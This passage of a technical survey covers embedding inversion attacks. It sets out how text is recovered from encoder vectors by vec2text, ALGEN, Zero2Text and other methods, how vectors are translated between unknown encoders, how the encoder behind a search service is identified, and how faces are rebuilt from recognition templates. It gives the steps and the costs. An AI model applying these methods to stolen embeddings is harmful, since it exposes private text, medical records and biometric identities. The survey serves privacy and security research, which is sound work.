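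Attribute inference also works on embeddings. Song and Raghunathan used 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author to train a classifier that picks a text's author out of several hundred from its embedding alone. The classifier did 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods of analysing writing style.

### Longer texts

Exact recovery falls quickly with length. For text-embedding-ada-002, Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8.0% of texts averaging 81 tokens. Seputis and colleagues got 8.1% for the longer texts. Both teams also tested the attack on collections with different average lengths, using an inverter for texts of up to 128 tokens:

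| Collection | Average tokens | BLEU, Morris and colleagues | BLEU, Seputis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 16 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Signal-1M | 24 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| MS MARCO | 72 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Natural Questions | 95 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| Robust04 | 127 | 15.5 | 14.8 |
| TREC-News | 128 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

Seputis and colleagues suspect that the gaps between the two columns come from different inverter versions and sample sizes. The inverter was trained on MS MARCO, so unfamiliar subject matter probably explains part of the decline. It can't explain all of it, because the attack did best on Quora, which was also new to the inverter.

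The inverter's training also matters. When Seputis and colleagues cut MS MARCO passages to 32 tokens, the 128-token inverter recovered only 4.8% of them exactly. Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9% with an inverter trained for that length. The cause is unclear, but it can't be shortness alone, since the 128-token inverter did very well on Quora's complete questions. It may have had trouble with passages that stop mid-sentence, which would have been rare in its training data. An attacker who doesn't know the length of a text could train several inverters and keep the guess whose embedding is closest to the target embedding.

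Retrieval systems, which find relevant passages for a language model, usually embed much longer texts than those Elaasar and Lopes tested. According to *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026), the default or recommended chunk sizes of four such systems range from 500 to 1,024 tokens. Even the smallest is about 25 times as long as the tested texts. This supports Cursor's view that existing attacks depend on short texts, at least for recovering exact wording.

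The gist of a long text is much easier to recover. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) connected embeddings of clinical trial summaries, which averaged 304 tokens, to a language model with eight billion parameters and trained it to write out the summaries. The embeddings of its reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.87 to those of the originals, compared with 0.70 for the published vec2text model. Further training on similar text raised vec2text to 0.77. When they embedded each section of a summary separately, vec2text reached 0.82, which suggests that splitting documents into smaller chunks makes them easier to recover. The scores don't measure how many facts the reconstructions got right, and they probably overstate the success, since summaries of different trials are quite similar. But the language model could also list differences between two trials from their embeddings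 alone, so a lot of the content was accessible.

Two studies of other methods also found that gist was easier to recover than exact wording. *Rep2Text* (2025) reconstructed text from a single vector inside a language model, which differs somewhat from an encoder's embedding. It recovered 46% of the words in 16-token texts and 30% in texts of 128 and 256 tokens, though the topic largely survived at 256. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), whose attack needs no trained inverter, scored the word overlap between the original and the reconstruction from 0 to 100. Scores stayed between 48 and 53 for texts of 16 to 128 tokens.

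A single vector can encode a much longer text exactly. *Memory Tokens* (2025) adjusted a vector until a language model could reproduce a given text from it, and this worked perfectly for texts of about 200 tokens. An ordinary encoder isn't trained to make exact reconstruction possible, so it may permanently discard some details, but it may also keep details that current attacks miss. For the 81-token texts, the best reconstructions by Morris and colleagues had an average similarity of 0.99 to the target, although only 8% were exact. The remaining errors barely changed the embedding, so a search guided by similarity could do little to correct them. It is therefore unclear how much a better attack could recover from a 500-token chunk.

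## Recovering text with little or no training data

Vec2text takes a lot of work to set up, and an attacker must repeat that work for each new encoder. Several newer attacks avoid most of it. Some need only a few thousand leaked texts paired with their embeddings, and others need no leaked pairs. These attacks usually recover the gist of a text and some of its names, but rarely its exact wording.

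### Imitating an encoder from leaked pairs

Vec2text also fails if the attacker cannot submit text to the encoder, for example because it is a company's private model. Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* that leaked pairs of texts and embeddings can partly make up for this lack of access.

The attacker uses the pairs to build an imitation of the victim's encoder, which produced the stolen embeddings. The imitation is a public encoder followed by a small adapter, trained so that its output for the leaked texts is close to their real embeddings. The attacker then runs a large amount of public text through the imitation and trains a language model to turn the resulting embeddings back into text. At the same time, the attacker trains another network to distinguish imitation embeddings from real ones, and trains the adapter to make them harder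 to distinguish. This makes the language model more likely to work on the stolen embeddings.

With 8,000 leaked pairs, the attack scored between 10 and 22 out of 100 on ROUGE-L for Wikipedia questions, film reviews and news. A language model trained directly on the same pairs scored between 5 and 15. These scores are low, given that random vectors scored about 7 to 10 in later tests of other attacks.

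The attack did much better on intensive-care notes. With 4,000 leaked pairs, it recovered 99% of patients' ages, 99% of their sexes and 79% of their diseases in the notes' first sentences. But the three published reconstructions are suspicious. Each copies the original almost exactly, including its abbreviations and figures, while replacing one or two words with synonyms. One changes "a history of cardiomyopathy" to "a past of cardiomyopathy", which a doctor would be unlikely to write. The attack enlarges its training data by making small word changes to the leaked texts, so these outputs look like altered copies of sentences the model had already seen. If the leaked set contained near-duplicates of the test notes, the recovery rates partly measure memorisation.

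### ALGEN's linear map

The attack in *ALGEN* needs at most about 1,000 pairs, because it trains no neural network on them. It has three steps:

1. The attacker picks an encoder of their own and trains a decoder, a language model that turns this encoder's embeddings into text. The training uses 150,000 public texts and takes three hours on one graphics processor. The attacker does this only once, whatever the victim's encoder.
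2. The attacker embeds the leaked texts with their own encoder, so that each text has two embeddings, and fits a linear map from the victim's embeddings to the attacker's.
3. The attacker applies the map to a stolen embedding and runs the decoder on the result.

The map is a table of numbers $W$. If $v_i$ is the victim's embedding of leaked text $i$ and $a_i$ is the attacker's, the best map makes the total squared error as small as possible:

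$$\min_W \sum_i \|a_i - v_i W\|^2$$

The solution is

$$W = (V^{T}V)^{-1}V^{T}A$$

where $V$ and $A$ contain the two sets of embeddings, one text per row. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and the attacker has two leaked pairs. The victim's (1, 0) corresponds to the attacker's (0.6, 0.8), and (0, 1) corresponds to (0.8, −0.6). A stolen embedding of (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 times the first known embedding plus 0.8 times the second. The map therefore combines the attacker's versions in the same proportions, which gives (1, 0).

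The inverse in the formula exists only if there are at least as many pairs as numbers in the victim's embedding. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 produces 1,536 numbers, so many maps would fit 1,000 pairs exactly. The usual remedy, a generalised inverse, gives the one with the smallest entries.

This matters for one of the paper's claims, that a single leaked pair is enough for a partly successful attack. With one pair, the smallest map sends every stolen embedding to a multiple of the same vector, the attacker's embedding of the one known text. The decoder therefore learns almost nothing about the stolen text. The scores fit this explanation, since one pair does only slightly better than random vectors:

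| What the decoder receives | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Random vectors | 7 |
| Stolen embeddings, map fitted on 1 pair | about 10 |
| Stolen embeddings, map fitted on 30 pairs | over 20 |
| Stolen embeddings, map fitted on 1,000 pairs | 38 to 46 |
| The attacker's own embeddings, no map needed | 54 |

The 1,000-pair results cover six encoders, including GTR-base and two from OpenAI. For four of them, Vec2text trained on the same 1,000 pairs scored between 5 and 17. The average similarity between the mapped embeddings and those the attacker's own encoder would have produced was 0.89 to 0.95, so most of the remaining error comes from the decoder, and a better decoder would probably recover more.

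The reconstructions are loose. On a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and invented names, the attack got 20 to 24 for named entities overall, 28 to 34 for organisations and 11 to 15 for dates. ROUGE-L fell to between 15 and 22 when the decoder had learned from general web text and the targets were MS MARCO search passages. But ROUGE-L can understate a leak. A decoder trained on English turned a French definition of an organic compound containing only carbon into "a chemical compound composed of carbon", which has the right subject but shares almost no words with the original.

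*Embedding Inference Attack* lists ALGEN as needing only leaked embeddings, without their texts. This seems to be a mistake, because the attacker has to embed those texts to fit the map. But an attacker with query access doesn't need a leak and can make 1,000 text-embedding pairs for less than a third of a cent at the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues used.

### Searching with a language model

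ZSinvert (2025) needs neither leaked pairs nor a model trained for the victim's encoder. According to *Embedding Inference Attack*, the attacker has an ordinary language model write candidate texts, submits them to the encoder, and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. The attacker then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects this rough draft, guided by the same comparison. The correction model needs to be trained only once, and the attacker can then use it for any encoder.

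ZSinvert uses far fewer queries than vec2text, but its reconstructions share only about half their words with the original. This is probably because a language model not trained on the encoder cannot identify which word caused the last small difference in similarity, something vec2text's corrector learns to do.

### Zero2Text, a map that improves during the attack

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, combined the two ideas. Their attack searches with a language model, as ZSinvert does, but also fits a linear map to reduce the number of queries. It starts with no pairs and collects them as it writes:

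1. A small language model proposes up to 1,000 possible next tokens for the sentence so far.
2. The attacker embeds each extended sentence with a local encoder. The current map converts these into estimates of the embeddings that the victim's encoder would produce.
3. The attacker submits only the most promising sentences to the victim's encoder, and refits the map using the true embeddings.
4. The attacker scores all the candidates again with the new map and keeps the best ten sentences.
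5. The attacker repeats this until the sentence ends or reaches 32 tokens.

Each score is the sum of two terms, one for how natural the token is in its context and one for how close the estimated embedding is to the stolen one. The second term gets more weight as the map's estimates become more accurate.

The map runs in the opposite direction to ALGEN's, from the attacker's embeddings to the victim's. Its formula also has an extra term:

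$$W = (A^{T}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{T}V$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The extra term keeps the entries of $W$ small and ensures that the inverse exists even when there are only a few pairs. The attacker submits 150 candidates for the first token, then up to 40 for each kept sentence at the second. This limit shrinks by a fifth with each further token, to about seven by the tenth. The attack used an average of 2,180 queries per text, which cost about a seventh of a cent at the 2023 price.

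Kim and colleagues tested the attack on 200 MS MARCO passages and 200 medical texts from PubMed. For comparison, they gave vec2text and ALGEN 1,000 pairs each, made from general web text. These are the ROUGE-L scores for MS MARCO:

| Encoder | vec2text, 1,000 pairs | ALGEN, 1,000 pairs | Zero2Text, no pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 9 | 14 | 19 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 8 | 16 | 23 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 8 | 14 | 26 |
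| text-embedding-3-large | 9 | 15 | 26 |

The PubMed scores were similar, between 17 and 26, which supports the claim that the attack does not depend on knowing the subject matter. A better local encoder raised the MS MARCO score for text-embedding-3-small to 29. The transfer attack by Huang and colleagues, also limited to 1,000 pairs, scored only 5 to 7.

About 10 of these points seem to come from the language model alone, since Zero2Text still scored 10 on PubMed when random noise scrambled the target embedding. The rest reflects a real but limited leak. For example, one MS MARCO passage introduced BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation, and mentioned its use in heating and ventilation. The reconstruction named BACnet and its purpose, left out heating and ventilation, and added that BACnet was the most widely used protocol in the industry.

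The comparison with vec2text is also less impressive than it looks. Zero2Text requires query access, which also lets an attacker make training pairs for vec2text cheaply, so few such attackers would be limited to the 1,000 pairs used in the comparison. With full training, vec2text had a ROUGE-L score of 86 on the short health-related instructions that Elaasar and Lopes embedded with text-embedding-3-small. Those texts were different and shorter, but that probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one between 86 and 26. The real advantage of Zero2Text is that an attacker can start immediately, without days of training.

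### Filling in all the words together

All of these attacks write text from left to right, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), from the search company Jina AI, instead uses a masked diffusion model, which starts with 32 blanks and predicts every token at once. The model takes the stolen embedding as an input at each layer. It then blanks out the 5% of tokens it is least confident about and predicts again. The whole process takes eight passes through the model.

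This method removes the need to query the encoder during the attack, but it still needs a lot of training data. Xiao trained a separate model for each encoder on two million texts. In a summary of the work, Xiao acknowledges that the attacker needs access to the encoder to produce this training data, but not afterwards. Once the model is trained, an attacker can work through a stolen database offline, so the encoder's owner would see no unusual traffic.

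The method's accuracy is hard to judge. The summary lists 81.3% of tokens correct as a key result for the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and two other open encoders reached 76% and 78.8%. But the paper describes all three figures as training accuracy, which may not carry over to new texts. They also come from a version that fills in the blanks one at a time from left to right, which is slower than predicting all the tokens at once. The best rate of exact recovery was 13.1%, and it is unclear whether that came from new texts. In a test on one sentence translated into ten languages, the average similarity between original and reconstruction was 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the encoder and how the blanks were filled in.

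The embedding clearly helps, since a similar language model without it got only 2.1% of tokens right. But the method never embeds its guesses to check them, which Xiao says explains the gap between it and vec2text. This is consistent with vec2text needing to re-embed its guesses to recover text exactly.

### What each attack costs

ZSinvert and Zero2Text work only if the attacker knows which encoder to query. *Embedding Inference Attack* shows that an attacker can sometimes identify the encoder through a search system built on it. The attacker submits a query and checks which candidate encoders would have returned the same documents. Odd queries, such as strings of random letters, can separate the candidates well. The method requires the documents to be public and the true encoder to be among the candidates, but the attacker doesn't need to see any embeddings.

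The cheapest attack depends on how many embeddings the attacker has stolen. For a single text, Zero2Text costs almost nothing and needs no preparation. For a million texts of 32 tokens, its queries would cost about $1,400 at the 2023 price, compared with about $10,000 for vec2text at its most thorough setting. Embedding the two million training texts for the diffusion method would cost about $6, and ALGEN's queries would cost less than a cent, however large the database. These figures exclude the attacker's computing time.

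Only vec2text has reliably recovered exact wording from current commercial encoders, and the diffusion method has occasionally done so on open ones. An attacker who wants to know what a document is about, or which organisation it mentions, may not need exact wording.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Training | Queries per text | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Query access and millions of pairs | Two models for each encoder | Up to about 3,200 | Exact wording of many short texts |
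| Transfer attack | About 8,000 leaked pairs, no query access | Imitation encoder and text model for each victim | None | Gist at best; ROUGE-L 10 to 22 |
| ALGEN | Up to 1,000 pairs, leaked or made by querying | One decoder for all encoders | None | Gist and some names; ROUGE-L 38 to 46, or 14 to 22 on unfamiliar subjects |
| ZSinvert | Query access | One correction model for all encoders | Far fewer than vec2text | Gist; about half the words |
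| Zero2Text | Query access | None | About 2,180 | Gist and some names; ROUGE-L 17 to 26 |
| Masked diffusion | Query access before the attack, to make two million pairs | One model for each encoder | None | At best 13% of texts exactly, on open encoders |

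## Stolen vectors from an unknown encoder

The attacks on text embeddings described so far need either query access to the victim's encoder or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. But some organisations run private encoders, and a stolen database may not record which encoder produced its vectors. The length of the vectors narrows the possibilities but may not identify the encoder, since several common open encoders produce vectors of 768 numbers and at least two of OpenAI's produce vectors of 1,536. A thief who knows the text behind even one vector can embed that text with each public encoder and look for a match, but can't do this with vectors alone.

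Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried to extract information from stolen vectors without knowing which encoder produced them. Their method, vec2vec, translates the vectors into the space of a different encoder that the thief can query. The thief can then use any attack that works on that encoder.

### The common-geometry hypothesis

Two encoders usually give the same text entirely different numbers. Translating between them without pairs of vectors for the same text is possible only if both arrange texts in a similar pattern, for example with football close to tennis and far from chemistry. Similarly, the distances between towns are enough to match the dots on two unlabeled maps of the same area, even if one map is upside down.

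The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that neural networks converge on a common arrangement of their representations as they grow. Jha and colleagues conjectured a stronger version, that if two networks have the same training objective and the same kind of data, a program can learn to translate between their embeddings without seeing any text that both have encoded.

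### How vec2vec learns to translate

The thief first embeds a large amount of ordinary text with their own encoder. These vectors and the stolen ones have no source texts in common. vec2vec then trains a neural network to translate vectors from each set into the other through a shared intermediate space.

Three main penalties guide the training. The first is for unrealistic output, which a second network judges, as in the GAN that Turati and colleagues used against FLoC. The second is for failed round trips. If $F_1$ translates into the thief's space and $F_2$ translates back, the penalty for a stolen vector $x$ is

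$$\|F_2(F_1(x)) - x\|^2$$

The third is for changes in pairwise similarity. If two stolen vectors have a similarity of 0.8, their translations should also have a similarity of about 0.8.

Requiring realistic vectors is not enough, because a translator could turn every football text into a realistic chemistry vector. The round-trip penalty doesn't catch this mistake if the return translation reverses it. The penalty for changing pairwise similarities discourages it, because the translated football vectors must keep their original similarities to the vectors for other subjects. For one pair of encoders, removing either the round-trip or the pairwise penalty reduced correct matches from 91% to zero.

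### Matching translated vectors to their texts

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million 64-token texts per side, drawn from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia passages. To test it, they embedded 8,192 new texts with both encoders, translated one set, and counted how often a translated vector was closer to its true counterpart than to any of the other 8,191. They used five open text encoders. Three of them (GTE, E5 and Stella) build on the same language model, BERT, and the other two (GTR and Granite) build on different ones. Without retraining, they also tested the translators on tweets and clinical notes. The table shows the lowest and highest share of correct matches across encoder pairs:

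| Texts | Candidates | Unrelated encoders, translated | Related encoders, translated | Related encoders, not translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia passages | 8,192 | 82–100% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% | 91–100% | 89–100% |
| Clinical notes | 8,192 | 1–60% | 46–100% | 59–100% |

The related encoders need no translation, presumably because they have kept much of BERT's coordinate system. On clinical notes, translation often made matching less accurate. For example, GTE vectors matched their E5 counterparts 98% of the time untranslated and 54% of the time after translation. A thief who suspects that a private encoder builds on BERT should therefore try the vectors untranslated.

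Unrelated encoders are the best test of translation, because their untranslated vectors almost never match. vec2vec did very well on familiar text but much worse on clinical notes, where half of the 14 unrelated pairs scored 12% or less. The worst pair, E5 and GTR, scored 1% in both directions. Even for that pair, the true counterpart ranked about 1,000th on average in one direction and 1,400th in the other, compared with about 4,100th in a random order.

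The clinical test was also easier than a real theft in one respect. The translator was trained on a million vectors that the victim's encoder had made from Wikipedia-type text, but someone who steals a hospital's database would have only vectors of clinical notes. They would have to train on those and on whatever similar text they could find to embed with their own encoder.

The thief also needs a large database. For one pair of unrelated encoders, vec2vec matched 1% of texts with 10,000 vectors from the unknown encoder, 81% with 50,000, and about 92% with a million.

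### From a match to the text

A correct match doesn't mean that the thief can read the text. In the matching test, the right answer was always among the 8,192 candidates, so picking it took only 13 bits of information, far less than a 64-token passage contains. Matching helps a thief who already has a list of likely texts, such as a company's standard letters, check which of them are in the stolen database. A thief without such a list has to reconstruct the text from a translated vector that is only roughly in the right place.

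On familiar text, the translated vectors' average similarity to the true ones was between 0.74 and 0.92. These numbers overstate accuracy, because embeddings from one encoder tend to share a large common component. For one pair of encoders, a baseline method that Jha and colleagues tested reached a similarity of 0.85 but matched almost no texts, while vec2vec reached 0.87 and matched 95%. Recovering exact wording requires much more precision than either method achieved, as the guesses about Nabo Gass showed.

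Jha and colleagues therefore tested for looser kinds of leak, starting with attribute inference. They embedded the names of possible attributes with the thief's encoder and picked those closest to each translated vector. For tweets, the closest of 19 topics was correct 24% to 38% of the time. The same method did about as well with the true encoder, so the method probably limited accuracy more than the translation did.

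For clinical notes, the thief got ten guesses per record from a list of 2,673 disease descriptions and succeeded if at least one was right. With vectors translated between unrelated encoders, the thief succeeded on 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% for untranslated vectors and 76% to 100% for a thief who knew the encoder. The untranslated vectors give a rough baseline for guessing without information from the record, since their coordinates have no meaning in the other encoder's space. Jha and colleagues do not report a better baseline, which would be to guess the ten most common diseases every time. That could succeed often because intensive-care patients tend to have several conditions. The translation probably leaks some medical information, but far less than the vectors leak to someone who can identify the encoder.

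They also used ZSinvert to reconstruct text from the translated vectors of 50 emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. The reconstruction of an email titled "Enron Bashing on Frontline" was a phrase about emails discussing an employee's complaint to the public, with the company's name garbled to "NROn". An email about an expense report ready for approval was reconstructed as one about an upcoming expense statement.

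Jha and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether each reconstruction would "leak any information about the original email", yes or no. For the best pair of encoders, it answered yes for 80% of the 50 emails, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The more serious problem is that a reconstruction can get a yes by revealing very little. One that conveys only that an email is about office expenses could pass, and so might a generic business email written without the vector. Jha and colleagues could have measured how often this happens by showing GPT-4o reconstructions of unrelated emails, but they did not. The examples show that some subjects and names survive, but the 80% is not an estimate of how much text a thief could recover.

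### Finding the map without adversarial training

vec2vec is slow and unreliable. Training took one to seven days on a graphics processor, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. In a separate test with 15 runs per pair, 14 reached 80% correct matches for a pair of related encoders, but only 3 did for an unrelated pair.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the neural network with a linear map that is close to a rotation. (A secret rotation is also one of the proposed protections for stored embeddings.) The method resembles the graph matching attacks on record encodings, but it starts with groups of texts instead of single records:

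1. Subtract the average vector from each pile and sort each pile into 20 clusters of similar vectors.
2. Measure how similar the clusters in each pile are to one another, and find the pairing of clusters that makes the two sets of similarities agree best.
3. Repeat this 30 times, and describe every vector by its similarity to all the cluster centres.
4. Pair each stolen vector with the average of the 50 homemade vectors whose descriptions are closest, and fit a rotation to these rough pairs.
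5. Apply the map, pair up the vectors again, and refit. Repeat this 50 to 100 times.

The second step works like this in a small case. Suppose the thief's own clusters are about football, tennis and chemistry, and the stolen ones are P, Q and R:

| Known clusters | Similarity | Stolen clusters | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| football and tennis | 0.70 | P and R | 0.65 |
| football and chemistry | 0.10 | P and Q | 0.15 |
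| tennis and chemistry | 0.20 | Q and R | 0.25 |

The program scores a pairing by multiplying the similarities it lines up and adding the products. Pairing P with football, R with tennis and Q with chemistry gives $0.70 \times 0.65 + 0.10 \times 0.15 + 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.52$. Swapping football and tennis gives 0.51, and the other pairings score lower. With 20 clusters there are more than two quintillion possible pairings, so the program searches for a good one instead of trying them all.

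Dar tested the method on the same five encoders with about 26,000 texts per side. It matched 96% to 100% of 8,192 new texts for every pair, including the pairs on which vec2vec did worst, and each run took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Dar used only the question and Wikipedia collection, so the test doesn't show whether the method also outperforms vec2vec on clinical notes.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues reran both methods in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (October 2026), using ten encoder pairs with 250,000 passages per side. They averaged over all runs instead of keeping the best, because a thief without matching pairs can't tell which run is best. Their score is the share of candidates that lie closer to the translated vector than the true counterpart does, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. vec2vec averaged 0.41 and was at or near chance for half the pairs. mini-vec2vec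 averaged 0.0003, and the team's own method, which searches for the cluster pairing more thoroughly, scored 0.0000.

The rerun may understate how well vec2vec works. Vec2vec scored only 0.29 and 0.31 on two pairs of related encoders, although Jha and colleagues had found training on a related pair to be quite stable. The training settings may therefore explain part of the gap. This hardly matters to a thief, who would use one of the linear methods.

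The evidence that a thief can align two text encoders' spaces without pairs is now stronger than when vec2vec appeared, but it comes almost entirely from the same five open encoders, three of which share a base model. Jha and colleagues also tried a much larger encoder, Qwen, and matched about 90% of texts among 1,024 candidates. None of these tests included a commercial encoder. Neither Dar nor Schnaus and colleagues tried to recover text from their more reliable maps. With the same decoder, a map fitted without pairs would probably do no better than ALGEN's, which was fitted on leaked pairs.

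### How far the geometry is shared

The hypothesis is weaker than these matching scores suggest. vec2vec did poorly with CLIP, which learns from images as well as text. Between CLIP and the five text encoders, it matched 0% to 72% of texts, depending on the pair. Schnaus and colleagues aligned image encoders with text encoders only coarsely. They also compared 14 kinds of data pairing across the sciences, such as tissue images with brain scans, and six gave results close to chance. They found no reliable way to tell from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough to align. A thief may have a rough check, since reconstructed text about football from a hospital's database would suggest that the map is wrong.

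Researchers also disagree about what converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared vision and language models and found that they agree well on which items are related but much less on exact distances. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that a statistical correction removes most of the growth in overall agreement as models get larger, and concluded that larger models agree more only about each item's close neighbours. Shi and colleagues show that the way the correction is applied could have caused this result, and consider the question open.

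Matching requires only approximate agreement. After Dar removed the average vector, the translated vectors had a similarity of only 0.49 to 0.71 to the true ones, yet nearly all of them matched because the other 8,191 candidates were further away. Reconstruction depends more on fine detail, where encoders seem to differ most.

### Identifying the encoder from search results

A thief can also use those differences to try to identify the encoder, if the owner of the stolen database uses the same encoder for a search service over public documents. The method of *Embedding Inference Attack* (July 2026) eliminates every candidate encoder that would have returned different documents from the service.

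A candidate remains only if the set of documents it returns has a Jaccard similarity of 1 with the service's set on every query. The order of the documents doesn't matter. If the service returns documents 12, 40 and 77 and a candidate returns 12, 40 and 81, they share two of the four distinct documents, a similarity of 0.5, so the candidate is ruled out.

The test used 13 open encoders and about 7,400 web passages, and a language model wrote one question per passage. When the service returned three documents, 17% of the questions could each identify the right encoder on their own. With five documents, 61% could, because longer lists are more likely to differ between encoders. All 11 strings of random letters also worked, probably because encoders have learned no common way to place them. In a chatbot with document search, the language model usually refused to answer such strings, but the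 program still listed the documents it had retrieved.

The service can hide results whose similarity to the query is below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, the random strings no longer identified the encoder, and only 2.6% of the questions did, so an attacker would need to try about 38 questions on average to find one that works. But the right threshold depends on the encoder. With one encoder, LaBSE, the share of relevant documents the search found fell from 54% to 2%.

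*The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) removed the need to have the documents in advance. The attacker sends the service several queries on one narrow topic, collects the passages it returns, and compares the candidate encoders on this small collection. If the service shows only a chatbot's answer, the attacker adds text to a query so that one particular encoder retrieves passages on a chosen topic and other encoders mostly don't. If the answer reflects those passages, the service probably uses that encoder.

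The test covered 53 encoders, of which the attacker had 19. The attack was right in 94.3% of attempts when it saw three unordered passages, and in 92.5% when it saw only the answers. For the other 34 encoders, the right response is that the encoder is not on the list. Always responding that way would score 64%, so the attack gains about 30 percentage points, which is still large.

Identifying the encoder helps a thief most when it is public or commercial, because the thief can then query it and train vec2text on its embeddings. If the encoder is private, these attacks can at most show that it is not on the thief's list of candidates. The thief's only remaining option is then to translate the stolen vectors into the embedding space of a known encoder.

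## Face and image embeddings

Face recognition systems also store embeddings, which can harm people even if nobody turns them back into pictures. Face embeddings are designed to show whether two photographs are of the same person, so anyone with two databases made with the same encoder can link their records. An attacker who reconstructs a face can do more harm by searching for the person online or using the picture to log in as them.

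### How a system stores and checks a face

*Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) describes a typical face login system. When a user enrols, an encoder computes an embedding of their photograph, called a template, which the server stores. At each login, the encoder computes an embedding of a new photograph, and the server lets the user in if it is close enough to the template. The operator sets this threshold by choosing a false-accept rate, the share of strangers the system would wrongly accept.

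Two photographs of the same person almost never give exactly the same embedding, so the server can't store a cryptographic hash of the embedding, as it would for a password. Fuzzy extractors, which turn slightly different inputs into the same secret code, are one attempt to solve this. Without some such protection, the stored embedding is a plain list of numbers that a thief can read.

Template inversion produces a face whose embedding is close to a stolen template. It relies on an image generator, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. The attacker has to find the list that gives the right face, and there are two common ways to do so:

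- **Search.** The attacker generates a face, embeds it, and keeps adjusting the generator's input until the embedding is close to the template. Like vec2text, this takes many queries for each target.
- **Training.** The attacker embeds a large collection of public photographs with the victim's encoder, then trains a small network to convert templates into the generator's input. After that, each stolen template takes a single pass.

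According to Prabhakar and colleagues, earlier attacks on unprotected templates reported success rates of over 90%.

### Two recent attacks

Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, used a generator that draws a person from an embedding made by one particular recogniser. They trained a three-layer network to translate other recognisers' templates into that recogniser's space, much as ALGEN does for text. They tested it on 1,000 celebrity portraits of people the network had never seen, and generated five faces per template. An attack succeeded if another recogniser accepted the face as the right person at a false-accept rate of 1%. The table shows the average over four such recognisers:

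| Recogniser that made the template | Accepted without translation | Accepted with translation |
|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 7.5% | 83.7% |
| IR152 | 6.2% | 77.2% |
| DCTDP | 5.6% | 84.4% |
| PartialFace | 5.5% | 83.9% |
| HFCF | 7.1% | 83.1% |
| MinusFace | 5.3% | 67.6% |

The middle column is a rough baseline because the generator received a template from a space it was not trained on, but the gap between the columns is so large that nearly all of the success must come from the template.

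The last four recognisers are meant to protect privacy by disguising the photograph before the encoder processes it, but they don't protect the embedding. Since the embedding still has to distinguish each person from everyone else, the disguise did little to stop the attack, except perhaps for MinusFace. Some reconstructed faces also passed Face++, a commercial face-comparison service.

In *CLIP-FTI*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the eyes, nose and mouth more accurately. For each training photograph, CLIP picks the closest match from a list of written descriptions of each feature. A small network learns to predict these choices from the template alone, and a second network combines its predictions with the template to produce an input for the face generator StyleGAN3.

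The attack was tested on templates that ArcFace, a widely used face recogniser, made from LFW, a public collection of faces. At a false-accept rate of 0.1%, ArcFace accepted 99.4% of the reconstructions when comparing them with the photograph used to make the template, and 81.7% when comparing them with a different photograph of the same person. The best earlier attack scored 95.0% and 46.6%. Another table in the paper gives 72.3% instead of 81.7% for what appears to be the same test, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

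### Passing the check and looking like the person

A face can pass one system's check without looking much like its owner, because the attack optimises the face for particular recognisers. Comparing the results across recognisers shows how much of the success carries over. These are the acceptance rates for faces that Dai and colleagues rebuilt from ArcFace templates, again at a false-accept rate of 0.1%:

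| Recogniser making the check | LFW | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.4% | 95.4% |
| ElasticFace | 91.6% | 91.8% |
| HRNet | 65.2% | 59.2% |
| AttentionNet | 43.6% | 23.1% |
| GhostNet | 27.6% | 23.0% |

ArcFace made the templates and ElasticFace guided the training, so only the last three rows test the attack on recognisers it had not used. A weaker recogniser also rejects more genuine photographs, so part of the decline may be due to the recognisers themselves. But 23% is still far above the 0.1% expected for strangers, so the reconstructions carry some of the person's identity.

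Both studies measure success by whether software accepts the reconstructed face, which doesn't settle whether a friend would recognise it. Dai and colleagues also measured how closely the reconstructions match the original photographs in brightness, contrast and structure. On LFW they scored 0.25, where 1 means identical. This low score doesn't show that the face is wrong, because a good recogniser ignores lighting, pose and background, and even a perfect likeness in a different pose would score low.

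Reconstructed faces are harder to judge than reconstructed text because they have no equivalent of an exact sentence match. The generator also supplies whatever the template lacks, such as skin texture and hair, and produces a convincing face from almost any input. A realistic face is therefore no evidence of a leak, just as a fluent sentence from a language model isn't.

But an imperfectly reconstructed face can do more harm than an imperfectly reconstructed sentence, because a face identifies its owner, which many sentences don't, and the owner can't replace it like a stolen password. A thief may also only want to pass a face recognition check. Prabhakar and colleagues cite reports from 2023 and 2026 that a printed photograph could unlock a large share of the smartphones on sale.

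### Identity in general image encoders

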